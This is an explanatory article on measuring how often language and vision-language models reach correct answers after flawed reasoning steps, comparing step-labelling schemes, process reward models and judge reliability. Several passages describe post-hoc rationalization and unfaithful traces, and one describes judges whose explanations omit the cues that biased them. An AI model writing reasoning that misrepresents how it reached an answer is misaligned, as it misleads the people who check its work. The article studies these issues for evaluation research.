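# Recovery from Reasoning Failures in Language and Vision-Language Models: Measuring Correct Answers That Follow Flawed Steps

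## What it means to recover from a reasoning failure

A large language model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. For a problem that takes several steps, it usually writes out its working before stating an answer. This working is called the model's trace, or chain of thought, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as a stream of synthetic text. A vision-language model also takes images, so its trace may contain claims about a picture, such as which bar in a chart is the tallest, alongside steps of inference.

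Developers train thinking models to write a long trace before answering; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Instruct models learn to follow instructions without that extended trace, but they still write out steps if the prompt asks for them. Benchmark prompts often do, so evaluators can compare traces from both kinds of model. Thinking models often do better on difficult problems, but Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) caution in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* that longer traces also make it easier to confuse deliberation with reliable reasoning.

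The usual measure for either kind is final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's stated result matches a reference answer. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade school word problems, every answer is an integer, so a program only has to compare two strings. This comparison ignores the model's intermediate steps, which is one reason high scores have not settled how good those steps are. Quanta Magazine contrasts a critique by Apple researchers, who reported "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, with the gold medals that models have since won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

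### Right answers and sound reasoning

Once someone grades the working as well as the answer, every attempt at a problem falls into one of four cells.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The working supports the answer | The answer is right although at least one step is wrong |
| Wrong answer | Rare: a slip in writing out the result, or a faulty answer key | An error runs through to the result |

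Recovery from reasoning failures is the top right cell, where a flawed trace ends in a right answer. Measuring it also requires the cell below, because flawed traces that ended in right answers have to be compared with those that did not. The bottom left cell, where a sound trace ends in a wrong answer, is close to empty, and on a strict definition it contains little besides clerical errors. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) collected faulty GPT-4 solutions for *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* and had to set aside some in which the model had reached the right answer but failed to output it in the required format, and others for which the reference answer itself was ambiguous or incorrect.

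*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to measure flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Checking the final answer easily filters out flawed traces that end in a wrong answer, but it misses those that end in the right one, and a student who reads such a trace as an example solution learns a wrong step. The paper therefore reports a trace error rate, which is the fraction of correctly answered problems in which the model wrote at least one incorrect step. Two of the training methods differed by only about a point in wrong final answers (23.5% and 22.3%), while their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%, although the human raters disagreed enough to make both trace error rates rough.

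The trace error rate and the Recovery Rate have the same numerator, the number of right answers that follow flawed traces. Uesato and colleagues divided it by the top row, all the right answers, while Nyandwi and colleagues divide it by the right-hand column, all the flawed traces. A model that seldom errs can have a low trace error rate even if it recovers badly when it does err.

### One wrong step, five right answers

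A small problem shows how varied the traces in the top right cell can be. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left: 46, 52, 54 or 60? The correct working is 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 20 = 52. Suppose the trace instead begins with "6 × 12 = 74". If the model carries 74 forward and makes no other mistake, it gets 54, which is one of the options, so checking the answer against them would not reveal the error. Each of the following continuations still ends at 52.

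| How the answer comes out right | What the model writes after "6 × 12 = 74" |
|---|---|
| It names the error and corrects it | "Wait, 6 × 12 is 72, not 74. So 72 − 20 = 52." |
| It silently replaces the wrong value | "The baker sells 20, and 72 − 20 = 52." |
| It abandons the branch with the error | "Going tray by tray is easier. Twenty rolls are one full tray and 8 from a second. That leaves 4 full trays and 4 rolls, and 48 + 4 = 52." |
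| A second error cancels the first | "The baker sells 22, and 74 − 22 = 52." |
| It guesses | "Some of those will be gone by closing time. Of the four options, 52 looks the most likely." |

A program that compares only the last number with the key gives all five traces full credit, because each ends in 52. That comparison is correct, but each trace should lead us to expect something different when the same model makes another mistake on a different problem.

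The explicit correction is the most encouraging. If the model tends to recompute its products and write down any discrepancy, it will probably catch other slips of this type, though recomputing a product would not fix a misread question. In the silent replacement, the value 72 came from some computation that the text does not show. That computation may work again, or it may fail when the numbers are too large for the model to multiply without written working, and nothing in the text would warn the reader. The tray-by-tray route shows that the model can solve the problem another way, but gives almost no evidence about whether it can detect a bad multiplication. Where a problem offers only one convenient route, the wrong product may well go uncorrected.

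The other two, cancellation and guessing, are unlikely to work reliably on new problems. Cancellation requires a second error that exactly offsets the first, here a misreading of 20 as 22, which is unlikely to happen again. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and far less often when no options are given. So a model that got all its right answers in this cell by cancellation and guessing could match another model's accuracy on one test and fall well behind it on the next.

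Ordinary usage would call only some of these recoveries. The explicit correction plainly is one, and the silent replacement probably is. The abandoned branch is a borderline case, since the model got round the error without repairing it. Cancellation and guessing are luck. The literature has tended to use the word more broadly, for any correct final answer that follows a flaw in the working, and it then needs further terms to sort the cases. Three of them recur below:

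- An explicit recovery is one in which the model writes that an error occurred and corrects it.
- In a silent recovery the answer comes out right although the trace never acknowledges the error.
- A lucky guess is a correct answer whose written reasoning is wrong or irrelevant.

Yee and colleagues distinguish faithful from unfaithful recoveries, and in their main text these match explicit and silent ones. But they instructed annotators to label a recovery faithful even if the model, without comment, redid the calculation or stated the right value directly after the error. The silent replacement in the table would thus probably count as faithful. An unfaithful recovery is closer to a line such as "74 − 20 = 52", where the correct product never appears and the subtraction as written is false. Anyone who reads their percentages as rates of explicit and silent recovery will overstate how often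 models admit a mistake.

### Three questions for an evaluator

When a flawed trace ends in a correct answer, an evaluator needs to know whether a failure really occurred, whether the answer depended on it, and what led the model back to the correct answer.

The step 6 × 12 = 74 is clearly a failure, but how the later steps are labelled depends on the grading rule. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that expresses something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They then labelled every step before it correct and every step from it onwards incorrect. The rule suited their purpose, which was to train a second model to predict whether the solution so far was free of error. It is unsuitable for studying recovery because the labels do not record the repair. The trace with the explicit correction receives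 the same labels as one that goes straight on to 54.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to advanced mathematics step by step, includes a grading prompt that requires a correct step to be right in all its content and consistent with all previous steps. A step that rests on an earlier error counts as incorrect, so a valid subtraction from the incorrect product 74 earns no credit. Read literally, the prompt could also reject the sentence "6 × 12 is 72, not 74", which is true but contradicts the step before it. A sensible grader would presumably accept the correction, but the prompt does not include this exception.

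Nyandwi and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling the trace as a whole. Their judge model reads each trace, marks each of seven kinds of failure as present or absent, and separately marks whether the model that wrote the trace corrected itself. In their scheme for text-only models, the wrong product is a factual error, a category that includes calculation mistakes. The trace with the explicit correction is therefore marked for both the error and the self-correction, and the analysis includes both marks. However, a mark for the whole trace does not record where the failure occurred or which later steps relied on it.

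An error's position affects whether the answer depends on it, and dependence can mean two things. In one sense, the answer depends on the error if carrying the error forward unchanged would have changed the result. In the baker's problem the result would have been 54, so the error was consequential, and equally so in all five cases, because the traces are identical up to that line. Yee and colleagues checked this by hand for the errors in their experiments. They discarded errors in numbers that had no bearing on the result, such as the number of a step or the figure in a name like "horse #7". A correct answer after such an error doesn't show recovery, because the error could not have affected the result.

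An evaluator may also ask whether the written steps leading to the answer use the wrong value, and the five cases differ on this. In the cancelled-error case, the final subtraction uses 74. The tray-by-tray count never uses it, and neither does the guess, as far as the written steps show. An error can therefore put the answer at risk when the model writes it, yet go unused when the model answers. Both facts are worth recording, because a single yes or no for "dependence" would lose one of them.

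The cause of the recovery is the hardest of the three to establish from text alone. In the cancellation example, "The baker sells 22" may be a misreading that happened to offset the first error. It may also be a post-hoc rationalization, i.e. reasoning that appears to have been built to fit an answer already chosen. In that case, the model's internal computation had already reached 52, and 22 was the number that made the arithmetic fit. Both explanations are consistent with the same text. A trace is often good evidence about the computation that produced an answer, but it is not a full record, and its written steps may be incomplete, composed after the fact or unfaithful to that computation.

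### From graded steps to a recovery rate

Grading steps as well as answers comes from work on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using GSM8K and 9,856 step labels derived from human annotation. They describe this as the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural language task. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues scaled the method up with human labels on individual steps, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 of these labels. Researchers use such labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

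Human labels are expensive, so later projects looked for substitutes. Math-Shepherd estimates the quality of a step by letting a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. But a false step such as "6 × 12 = 74" gets a good score if the model reliably recovers from it. *LeanPRM*, from October 2026, is part of a newer effort to base step labels on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

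This work aimed to find bad steps rather than to study recovery, and it mostly treated what happened after a bad step as a nuisance. A few 2023 papers, reviewed in Yee and colleagues, came closer. Dziri and colleagues observed that a local error may either spread or be resolved later in the chain, and argued on theoretical grounds that spreading should far outweigh recovery as chains grow long. Lanham and colleagues, and separately Leo Gao, altered reasoning traces and found that the final answer often stayed the same. Researchers generally inferred from such results that recovery is a bad sign, because if the answer stays the same when the reasoning is damaged, the reasoning presumably did not produce it.

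Yee and colleagues studied error recovery in 2024 and questioned the inference that a correct answer after a flawed step counts against the written reasoning. If a model states its mistake and fully corrects it, the written reasoning does lead to the right answer, so the recovery is not evidence against that reasoning. To distinguish such recoveries from those the text doesn't explain, they altered numbers in correct solutions and had the model continue from the altered text. An experimenter who introduces the error knows that a failure occurred and can check beforehand that it would lead to a wrong answer. They relied on human readers to judge how the model recovered the correct answer.

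In August 2026, Nyandwi and colleagues introduced the Recovery Rate, the share of traces with at least one marked failure that end in the correct answer. They counted failures that arose without interference in 15,282 traces from 15 models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The rate covers far more than planted arithmetic slips, including logic puzzles, specialist knowledge and errors in reading images. But it loses two advantages of planting errors, because a judge must decide whether a failure occurred and nobody has checked whether the answer depended on it. All five of the baker's traces would raise the rate if the judge marked the 74 as a failure.

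## Defining the failures to be marked

Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to check each trace for seven failure modes. Four modes apply to both text and image traces, and the other three are specific to each kind. The examples below are invented, and all but the last use the baker's problem (6 trays of 12 rolls, 20 sold, 52 left).

| Failure mode | Traces | The judge marks it when the model | Example |
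|---|---|---|---|
| Logical failure | Text and image | Makes an invalid inference, a contradiction or a non-sequitur | "The baker sold 20 rolls, so every tray is now short of some." |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Text and image | Appears to start from the answer and then make up reasons for it | "It's 52. Six trays with some rolls sold would come to about that." |
| Shortcut | Text and image | Jumps to the conclusion without a necessary step | "Six trays, 20 rolls sold, so 52 are left." |
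| Lucky guess | Text and image | Gets the right answer by invalid or irrelevant reasoning | "The middle options are usually right, so 52." |
| Factual error | Text only | Gives a wrong fact, definition, formula or calculation | "6 × 12 = 74." |
| Context misread | Text only | Answers the wrong question, or misreads a value or constraint | "The baker makes another 20, so 72 + 20 = 92." |
| Knowledge gap | Text only | Lacks a concept, formula or fact that the problem needs | "I'm not sure how many a baker's dozen is, so I'll use 12." |

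Three failure modes apply only to images. In visual hallucination, the model describes something that is not in the picture. In visual neglect, it overlooks a detail it needs to answer the question. In language bias, it relies on stereotypes or the wording of the question instead of the picture.

A single marked failure makes a trace flawed, so the most vaguely defined failure mode matters as much to the Recovery Rate as the most clearly defined one.

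### Four shared modes, four kinds of judgement

A logical failure is an error in a step, where a statement contradicts what precedes it or does not follow from it. The judge has to identify the statement, so another reader can check it. Logical failure was the most common mark in the text traces, appearing on 3,229 of 8,282.

A shortcut omits a step, which may be harmless. Whether anything is missing depends on which steps the reader considers necessary, and few people would ask to see 72 − 20 worked out digit by digit. Of the text traces that GPT-4o marked for a shortcut, 23.1% ended in the right answer, compared with 3.7% of those it marked for a factual error. Many traces have several marks, so these two modes alone don't explain the difference, but it is consistent with the idea that a model can sometimes do a step without writing it down. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, instruct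 models took more shortcuts than thinking models (34.2% of traces against 20.3%) and also scored higher (58.4% against 54.1%). Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts work, which is plausible, but the averages don't show that the traces with shortcuts were the ones that reached the right answer.

The shortcut mark may also apply to answers with no working. GPT-4o found no step-by-step reasoning in 495 text traces and 615 image traces, and about half of these 1,110 answers were correct. If GPT-4o also marked them as shortcuts, as the criterion suggests it should, each correct answer counted as a recovery even though it contained no reasoning to recover from.

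Other researchers treat omissions differently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had physicists and language models look for errors in 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Their rules allow omitted derivations and plausible unsupported claims, so a step is wrong only if it asserts something false. A jump straight to 52 would not be an error under these rules, but GPT-4o could mark it as a failure.

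To mark a trace as post-hoc rationalization, the judge has to infer from the text alone that the model chose its answer before composing its reasons, none of which need be false. The full criterion also requires that the reasoning not support the conclusion, which would exclude cases where a model saw the answer at once and then wrote a valid proof. The one-line definition in the judge's prompt omits this condition, so GPT-4o may have marked some valid proofs as well. The label matters because GPT-4o applied it to 79.1% of the traces from thinking models on VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles. Since the label is a claim about what caused the text, checking it would take an experiment, such as altering the reasoning to see if the answer changes.

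The label "lucky guess" describes a whole attempt and applies only when the final answer is correct. Misreading a question, by contrast, can lead to either a right or a wrong answer. Any trace that counts as flawed only because it was marked a lucky guess is therefore automatically a recovery, which makes the recovery rate partly circular.

### How a definition moves the rate

Suppose a narrow definition of failure marks *n* traces, and a share *r* of them end correctly. A broader definition marks *m* more, and a share *a* of these end correctly. The recovery rate changes from *r* to

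(*nr* + *ma*) / (*n* + *m*),

which is an increase whenever *a* is greater than *r*.

In practice *a* is usually high, because almost every trace with a wrong answer already counts as flawed. Zheng and colleagues found an error in more than 99% of cases where the final answer was wrong, and all 83 wrong-answer traces in the physics study contained one. A broader definition therefore adds mostly right-answer traces that looked clean before, which pushes the rate up.

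The physics traces show how large the effect can be. Of the 107 traces that contained an error, 24 reached the right answer, a recovery rate of 22%. Another 130 traces reached the right answer without an error. If Yeadon and colleagues had counted omitted derivations as errors, and this had caught 30 of those 130 traces, the recovery rate would have been 54 out of 137, or 39%, for the same models, traces and answers.

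Yee and colleagues excluded false statements that have no bearing on the result. Counting them as errors, as the physics rules do, raises the rate in the same way.

### Whole traces or single steps

Labelling the whole trace, as GPT-4o did, is quick, and it suits failures such as a knowledge gap that may not belong to any one sentence. But the label doesn't record where the failure occurred, so it can't show that the correct answer came afterward. Suppose a model writes "6 × 12 = 72, and 72 − 20 = 52. To check, 52 + 20 = 74, close enough." The trace contains a factual error and ends in the right answer, so it counts as a recovery, even though the model reached 52 before it made the mistake.

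Long traces leave room for failures after the model has committed to an answer. Nyandwi and colleagues located four behaviours, including self-correction, in a sample of thinking-model traces, and found that the models committed to an answer between 79% and 94% of the way through on average. None of the four behaviours was a failure mode, so the number of failures after the answer remains unknown.

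Step labels would let an evaluator remove those late failures, which would lower the rate. They also require deciding what counts as a step. Many projects split solutions at blank lines, but Zheng and colleagues found that some models put a blank line after every fragment and others hardly used them. The researchers therefore had a language model divide the solutions again before annotation.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) establishes that an error came before the correct answer without labelling steps. It compares the conclusion of a model's thinking with the final answer the model gives afterwards. It counts only wrong conclusions followed by right answers, which excludes errors that the model repairs while still thinking. In ordinary runs, the highest figure was 1.9% of all runs, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model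 on GSM8K. In another 15.6%, both the conclusion and the answer were wrong, so the model recovered in about 11% of the runs with a wrong conclusion. Counting the repairs made during thinking would have raised this rate.

### First errors and inherited errors

Most step-labeling schemes mark the first wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, which contains 3,400 solutions, annotators mark the earliest error or record that there is none. Zheng and colleagues stop labeling at the first error because whether later steps count as correct is debatable. If a model calculates *x* = 2 where the correct value is 3, its subsequent algebra may be valid but still lead toward a wrong result.

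This is enough to find flawed solutions with right answers. They made up 3.5% of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Like the trace error rate, these are shares of the right answers, and they can't be converted into a natural recovery rate. The benchmark was designed to have equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem set, so the fraction of its flawed solutions that reach right answers partly reflects that choice.

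*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and deletes everything after the first wrong step. This produces clean data for training an error detector, but it also removes any repair, so the remaining text can't show how a model recovered.

Marking only the first error in each trace gives the same recovery rate as marking every error, as long as the evaluator keeps the final answers and counts traces, because one error is enough to make a trace flawed. The rates can differ if the evaluator also considers whether the marked error was serious. The physics annotators were told to mark step 2 in a worked example where that step gives a body's starting height as 2*R* instead of *R*, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. An evaluator who kept only that label and discarded traces whose marked error was harmless would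 lose traces in which a serious error followed a trivial one. This could raise or lower the recovery rate, depending on the final answers in those traces.

*STEPS* (2026), a method for training models on their own solutions, uses a labelling prompt that asks for root causes instead, with up to three spans per solution. Root causes are closer to what researchers studying recovery want to know, but the prompt is for solutions with wrong answers, where there is a bad result to explain. In a trace with a right answer, an annotator would have to judge which error would have led to a wrong answer if the model had not corrected it. Yeadon and colleagues chose the earliest false step to avoid a second, less reliable judgement about causal importance.

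The alternative to stopping at the first error is to separate new errors from inherited ones. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, do this most explicitly. They call a step a native error if it contains a mistake of its own, and an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but rests on at least one incorrect premise. The premises of a step are the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify it, so that removing any one of them would make verification impossible. Their procedure has three stages:

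1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. A language model checks the step for mathematical errors on its own, and for logical consistency against its premises alone. A step that fails either check is a native error.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but has an incorrect premise, the program relabels it as an accumulation error.

In the baker's traces, the links distinguish cases where later steps avoid the error from cases where they use it, which a first-error label would lump together. "6 × 12 = 74" is a native error in every trace. If the model then writes "74 − 20 = 54", the subtraction is an accumulation error. The tray-by-tray count does not use 74, so its steps are correct. In the trace where two mistakes cancel, "The baker sells 22" is a second native error and "74 − 22 = 52" is an accumulation error, even though 52 is right.

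*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of puzzle solving, calls the last case "fortuitous correctness". Its annotators split each step into a premise and a conclusion, and they use this label when a flawed premise happens to give a correct conclusion. If the conclusion is also wrong, the step is a compounded failure.

The accuracy of the premise links depends on the model that draws them. On problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the true premises, but about 30% of the links it proposed were spurious. A false link from a sound step to a wrong one would make the sound step look as if it had inherited an error, and might hide a repair.

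Separating inherited errors from new ones does not change a rate that counts traces, because every trace with an inherited error also contains a new one. But it can greatly change a rate that counts errors. Suppose ten flawed traces each contain one wrong step and end correctly, while ten others each contain one new error and three steps that inherit it, and end wrongly. The recovery rate is 50% whether it counts traces or new errors, but 20% if it counts all wrong steps, because only 10 of the 50 occur in traces that recover.

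Schemes also differ on when an inherited error ends. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound, a later step that only restates an earlier error counts as correct, but one that uses the error to advance the argument counts as wrong. The later step is given the same error type as the original, so if a model imagines a dog's bark and then chooses an answer because of it, both steps are marked as errors about what is in the recording. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels a step incorrect if it builds on a mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Of the schemes compared here, this one records recovery most directly, because the labels change from incorrect to correct when the model recovers.

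They had a practical reason for this. They tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions, all with right answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other contained errors that the solving model had corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%.

### Hypotheses tried and dropped

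A model may try an approach, find that it fails and move on. The attempt itself is not a mistake, but the model may write something false along the way, and the rules conflict on whether to mark that statement as a failure.

Yeadon and colleagues allow the model to propose, test and abandon an approach, but count any false claim it makes in the process as an error. They adopted this rule because annotators in a pilot study disagreed about exploration more than about anything else. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failures in coding agents (models that edit software over many steps), is more lenient. It counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so wrong hypotheses are not penalized while the agent is still considering several.

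The prompt that Nyandwi and colleagues gave GPT-4o has no rule for whether a false claim in a discarded attempt counts as a failure, so this was left to GPT-4o's judgment. The prompt lists hypothesis testing as a behaviour to mark separately and limits marking to what is clearly demonstrated.

Counting such claims as failures raises the recovery rate if the models usually go on to answer correctly. It would also affect thinking models more than instruct models, since thinking models tested hypotheses in 42.8% of their traces on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, and instruct models did so in 12.8%. If GPT-4o treated discarded attempts as failures, part of any difference in recovery between the two groups could reflect how they explore rather than how well they repair mistakes.

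### One trace under two schemes

Here is another way to solve the baker's problem:

1. "Perhaps the baker sells the same number from each tray. 20 ÷ 6 = 4, so each tray keeps 8."
2. "But 6 × 4 is 24, and only 20 were sold. Drop that."
3. "There are 6 × 12 = 72 rolls in total."
4. "72 − 20 = 52."

| | Rule from the physics study | Rule from *TrajAudit* |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | Yes, in step 1, because 20 ÷ 6 is not 4 | No, because the model was still exploring and never settled on the approach |
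| Final answer | Correct | Correct |
| Effect on the recovery rate | Counts as a flawed trace that recovered | Does not enter the calculation |

Suppose a model writes 100 traces. Twenty contain a committed error and end in a wrong answer, ten contain a committed error and end in the right one, ten are like the trace above, and the other 60 are sound. Under the physics rule, 20 of 40 flawed traces recover, or 50%. Under the *TrajAudit* rule, 10 of 30 recover, or 33%.

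## Labelling traces and checking the labels

After an evaluator defines failure, a human or automatic judge has to apply the definition to thousands of traces. The judge may mistakenly flag a sound trace or pass a flawed one. Flawed traces with right answers are usually few, so wrongly flagging a few of the many sound traces can double the measured recovery rate.

### Who or what can judge a trace

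Researchers measure every other judge against trained people, who cost the most. Labelling the steps of 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human work, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, the 15,282 traces that Nyandwi and colleagues labelled would take one person about 38,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work. Most of those traces answer easier questions than Olympiad problems, so they would take less time, but the work would still exceed most research budgets. Researchers have no outside standard for human accuracy, so they usually report how much annotators agree.

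A general language model given a rubric (written criteria for each label) is far cheaper and can apply any definition that fits in a prompt, including vague ones such as post-hoc rationalization. Its accuracy varies with the model and the difficulty of the problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on *ProcessBench*, where a judge must identify the first wrong step in a flawed solution and recognize when a solution has no errors. The table compares GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model.

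| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flawed solutions where it names the first error | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o: sound solutions it passes | 91.2% | 76.6% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B: flawed solutions where it names the first error | 72.0% | 68.0% | 55.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B: sound solutions it passes | 96.4% | 90.4% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

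GPT-4o reported errors in almost a quarter of the error-free MATH solutions and over 40% of those from OlympiadBench. The benchmark understates how well GPT-4o would label whole traces as flawed, because naming the wrong step in a flawed solution counts as a miss even though the whole-trace label would be correct.

Later models do much better. *Hard2Verify* scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps they accept and the share of wrong steps they catch, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 reached 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B 78.1%, while GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%. The benchmark also reports the harmonic mean of the two shares, and the two averages together imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. A judge like this would find few flaws of any kind in advanced mathematics.

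Small models from 2026 still make many mistakes when judging reasoning steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark built by planting errors in correct solutions. When not given the correct answer, the models judged between 70% and 82% of steps correctly and found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases.

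An evaluator gets labels from a process reward model by picking a score below which a step counts as wrong. Qwen's model beats GPT-4o in every comparison in the table above, but such results may not carry over to harder problems. At finding first errors, the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Its balanced accuracy on single steps in *Hard2Verify* was 55.8%.

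These models can also err in opposite directions. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly classified 90.8% of correct steps and 42.9% of wrong ones. For Skywork-PRM-7B, the figures were 22.7% and 93.0%, so it would flag nearly every long trace and make nearly every right answer look like a recovery. Even the Qwen model would flag 62% of sound ten-step traces if it wrongly flagged 9.2% of correct steps, independently at each step. It does much better than that on *ProcessBench*, so an evaluator should measure false alarms on whole traces of the kind under study.

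Process reward models are more often too lenient than too strict. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones even in failed solutions. Leniency matters most when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that every open process reward model they tested, apart from their own, caught fewer than half of the errors in such solutions.

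One cause is training on outcome-based labels like those of Math-Shepherd, which give credit to a wrong step if the model recovers from it. Xie and colleagues compared labels of this type with human labels and found that they were only 61% to 67% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% when they used a language model to find continuations that explicitly corrected the step and stopped counting those as evidence that the step was right. These labels are still a poor choice for measuring recovery.

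Zhang and colleagues also compared outcome-based labels with those of a language model on 860,000 solutions, and kept the roughly 40% for which both methods put the error in the same place. A process reward model they trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples was better at finding errors than models trained on either set of automatic labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train these models without human labels. The resulting models beat a language-model judge by 8 to 14 points on *ProcessBench*, but catching errors was still generally harder than recognising sound solutions.

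A program can check the steps in some problems. A calculator will always reject "6 × 12 = 74", and *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) leaves calculation errors out of its language-model judge's instructions because function calls can often handle them. Proof checkers such as Lean do the same for formal inferences. They check formal steps reliably and with little compute, but someone first has to translate the prose, and may misstate the step or correct it without saying so. A calculator would also accept "74 − 22 = 52", where the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is a misreading. Mechanical checks can't determine whether a model chose its answer before writing its reasons, or whether a bar in a chart is the tallest.

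### How GPT-4o's marks were checked

Nyandwi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the model's full output. GPT-4o then returned more than two dozen yes-or-no marks in one reply, covering the seven failure modes and behaviours such as planning and self-correction. For image traces, they do not list the picture among the inputs, although a judge would need it to mark visual hallucination.

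They checked the marks against other models and against people, and reported both results with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects agreement for the amount that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of traces on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each judge gave as many marks as in the actual labelling, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

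Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. Suppose two judges each mark 10 of the same 100 traces as lucky guesses, with four traces in common. Both leave 84 traces unmarked, so they agree on 88%. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, so kappa is 0.33. If each had marked half the traces, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. GPT-4o marked between 2.7% and 11.8% of text traces as lucky guesses, depending on the benchmark and the type of model, so even a high percentage of agreement on that label could be mostly due to chance.

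For the first check, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash labelled 600 MATH-500 traces. Their kappa with GPT-4o ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction and from 0.51 to 0.59 for hypothesis testing. Averaged over what Nyandwi and colleagues call "all behaviors", agreement ranged from 83.7% to 88.8% and kappa from 0.46 to 0.56. For the second check, people read 120 text traces and made 720 decisions about six behaviours. They agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.90.

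Neither result gives an error rate for the failure marks that the Recovery Rate depends on. The human check covered the six behaviours central to the paper's main argument, which is about how behaviours such as self-correction relate to right answers. The average over "all behaviors" may not include the failure modes, and even if it does, an average over so many labels could hide one on which the judges barely agree. The cross-model check covered only mathematics, and neither check covered image traces.

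In a third test, Nyandwi and colleagues simulated random labelling errors by flipping 5% to 20% of the behaviour marks, then recalculated how much more often models were right when each behaviour was present. The ranking of behaviours hardly changed, but the test did not cover the failure marks or the Recovery Rate. Random flips also can't reproduce a judge's systematic errors, such as leniency towards traces with right answers.

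*BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning, checked its judge model separately for each label against 100 traces labelled by two people. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.84 for four labels and between 0.30 and 0.46 for two more. Two others stayed below 0.3, so the study dropped them. If the label for one of the seven failure modes were equally unreliable, it would still affect the Recovery Rate.

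High agreement between model judges is weaker evidence of correct labels than it seems, because judges with similar training may make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among model judges did not fix unreliability in general, because the votes were not independent. Under its formula for jury accuracy, the majority of three judges who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right 81.6% of the time, only 1.6 percentage points better than a single judge.

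### When the judge knows the answer

A judge that knows a trace's final answer may let it influence the labels. It may excuse an odd step as loose wording if the answer is right, but search until it finds a step to blame if the answer is wrong. This answer leakage can directly bias the Recovery Rate, which compares flawed traces that reached a right answer with flawed traces that reached a wrong one.

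Model judges have related weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses "fallacy oversight" for a judge's tendency to ignore errors in the steps and look only at the final result. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that cues about who wrote a response, or when it was written, shifted model judges' verdicts, and that the judges' explanations often didn't mention those cues. So if the answer influenced GPT-4o's marks, the short justification it wrote for each trace might not mention that.

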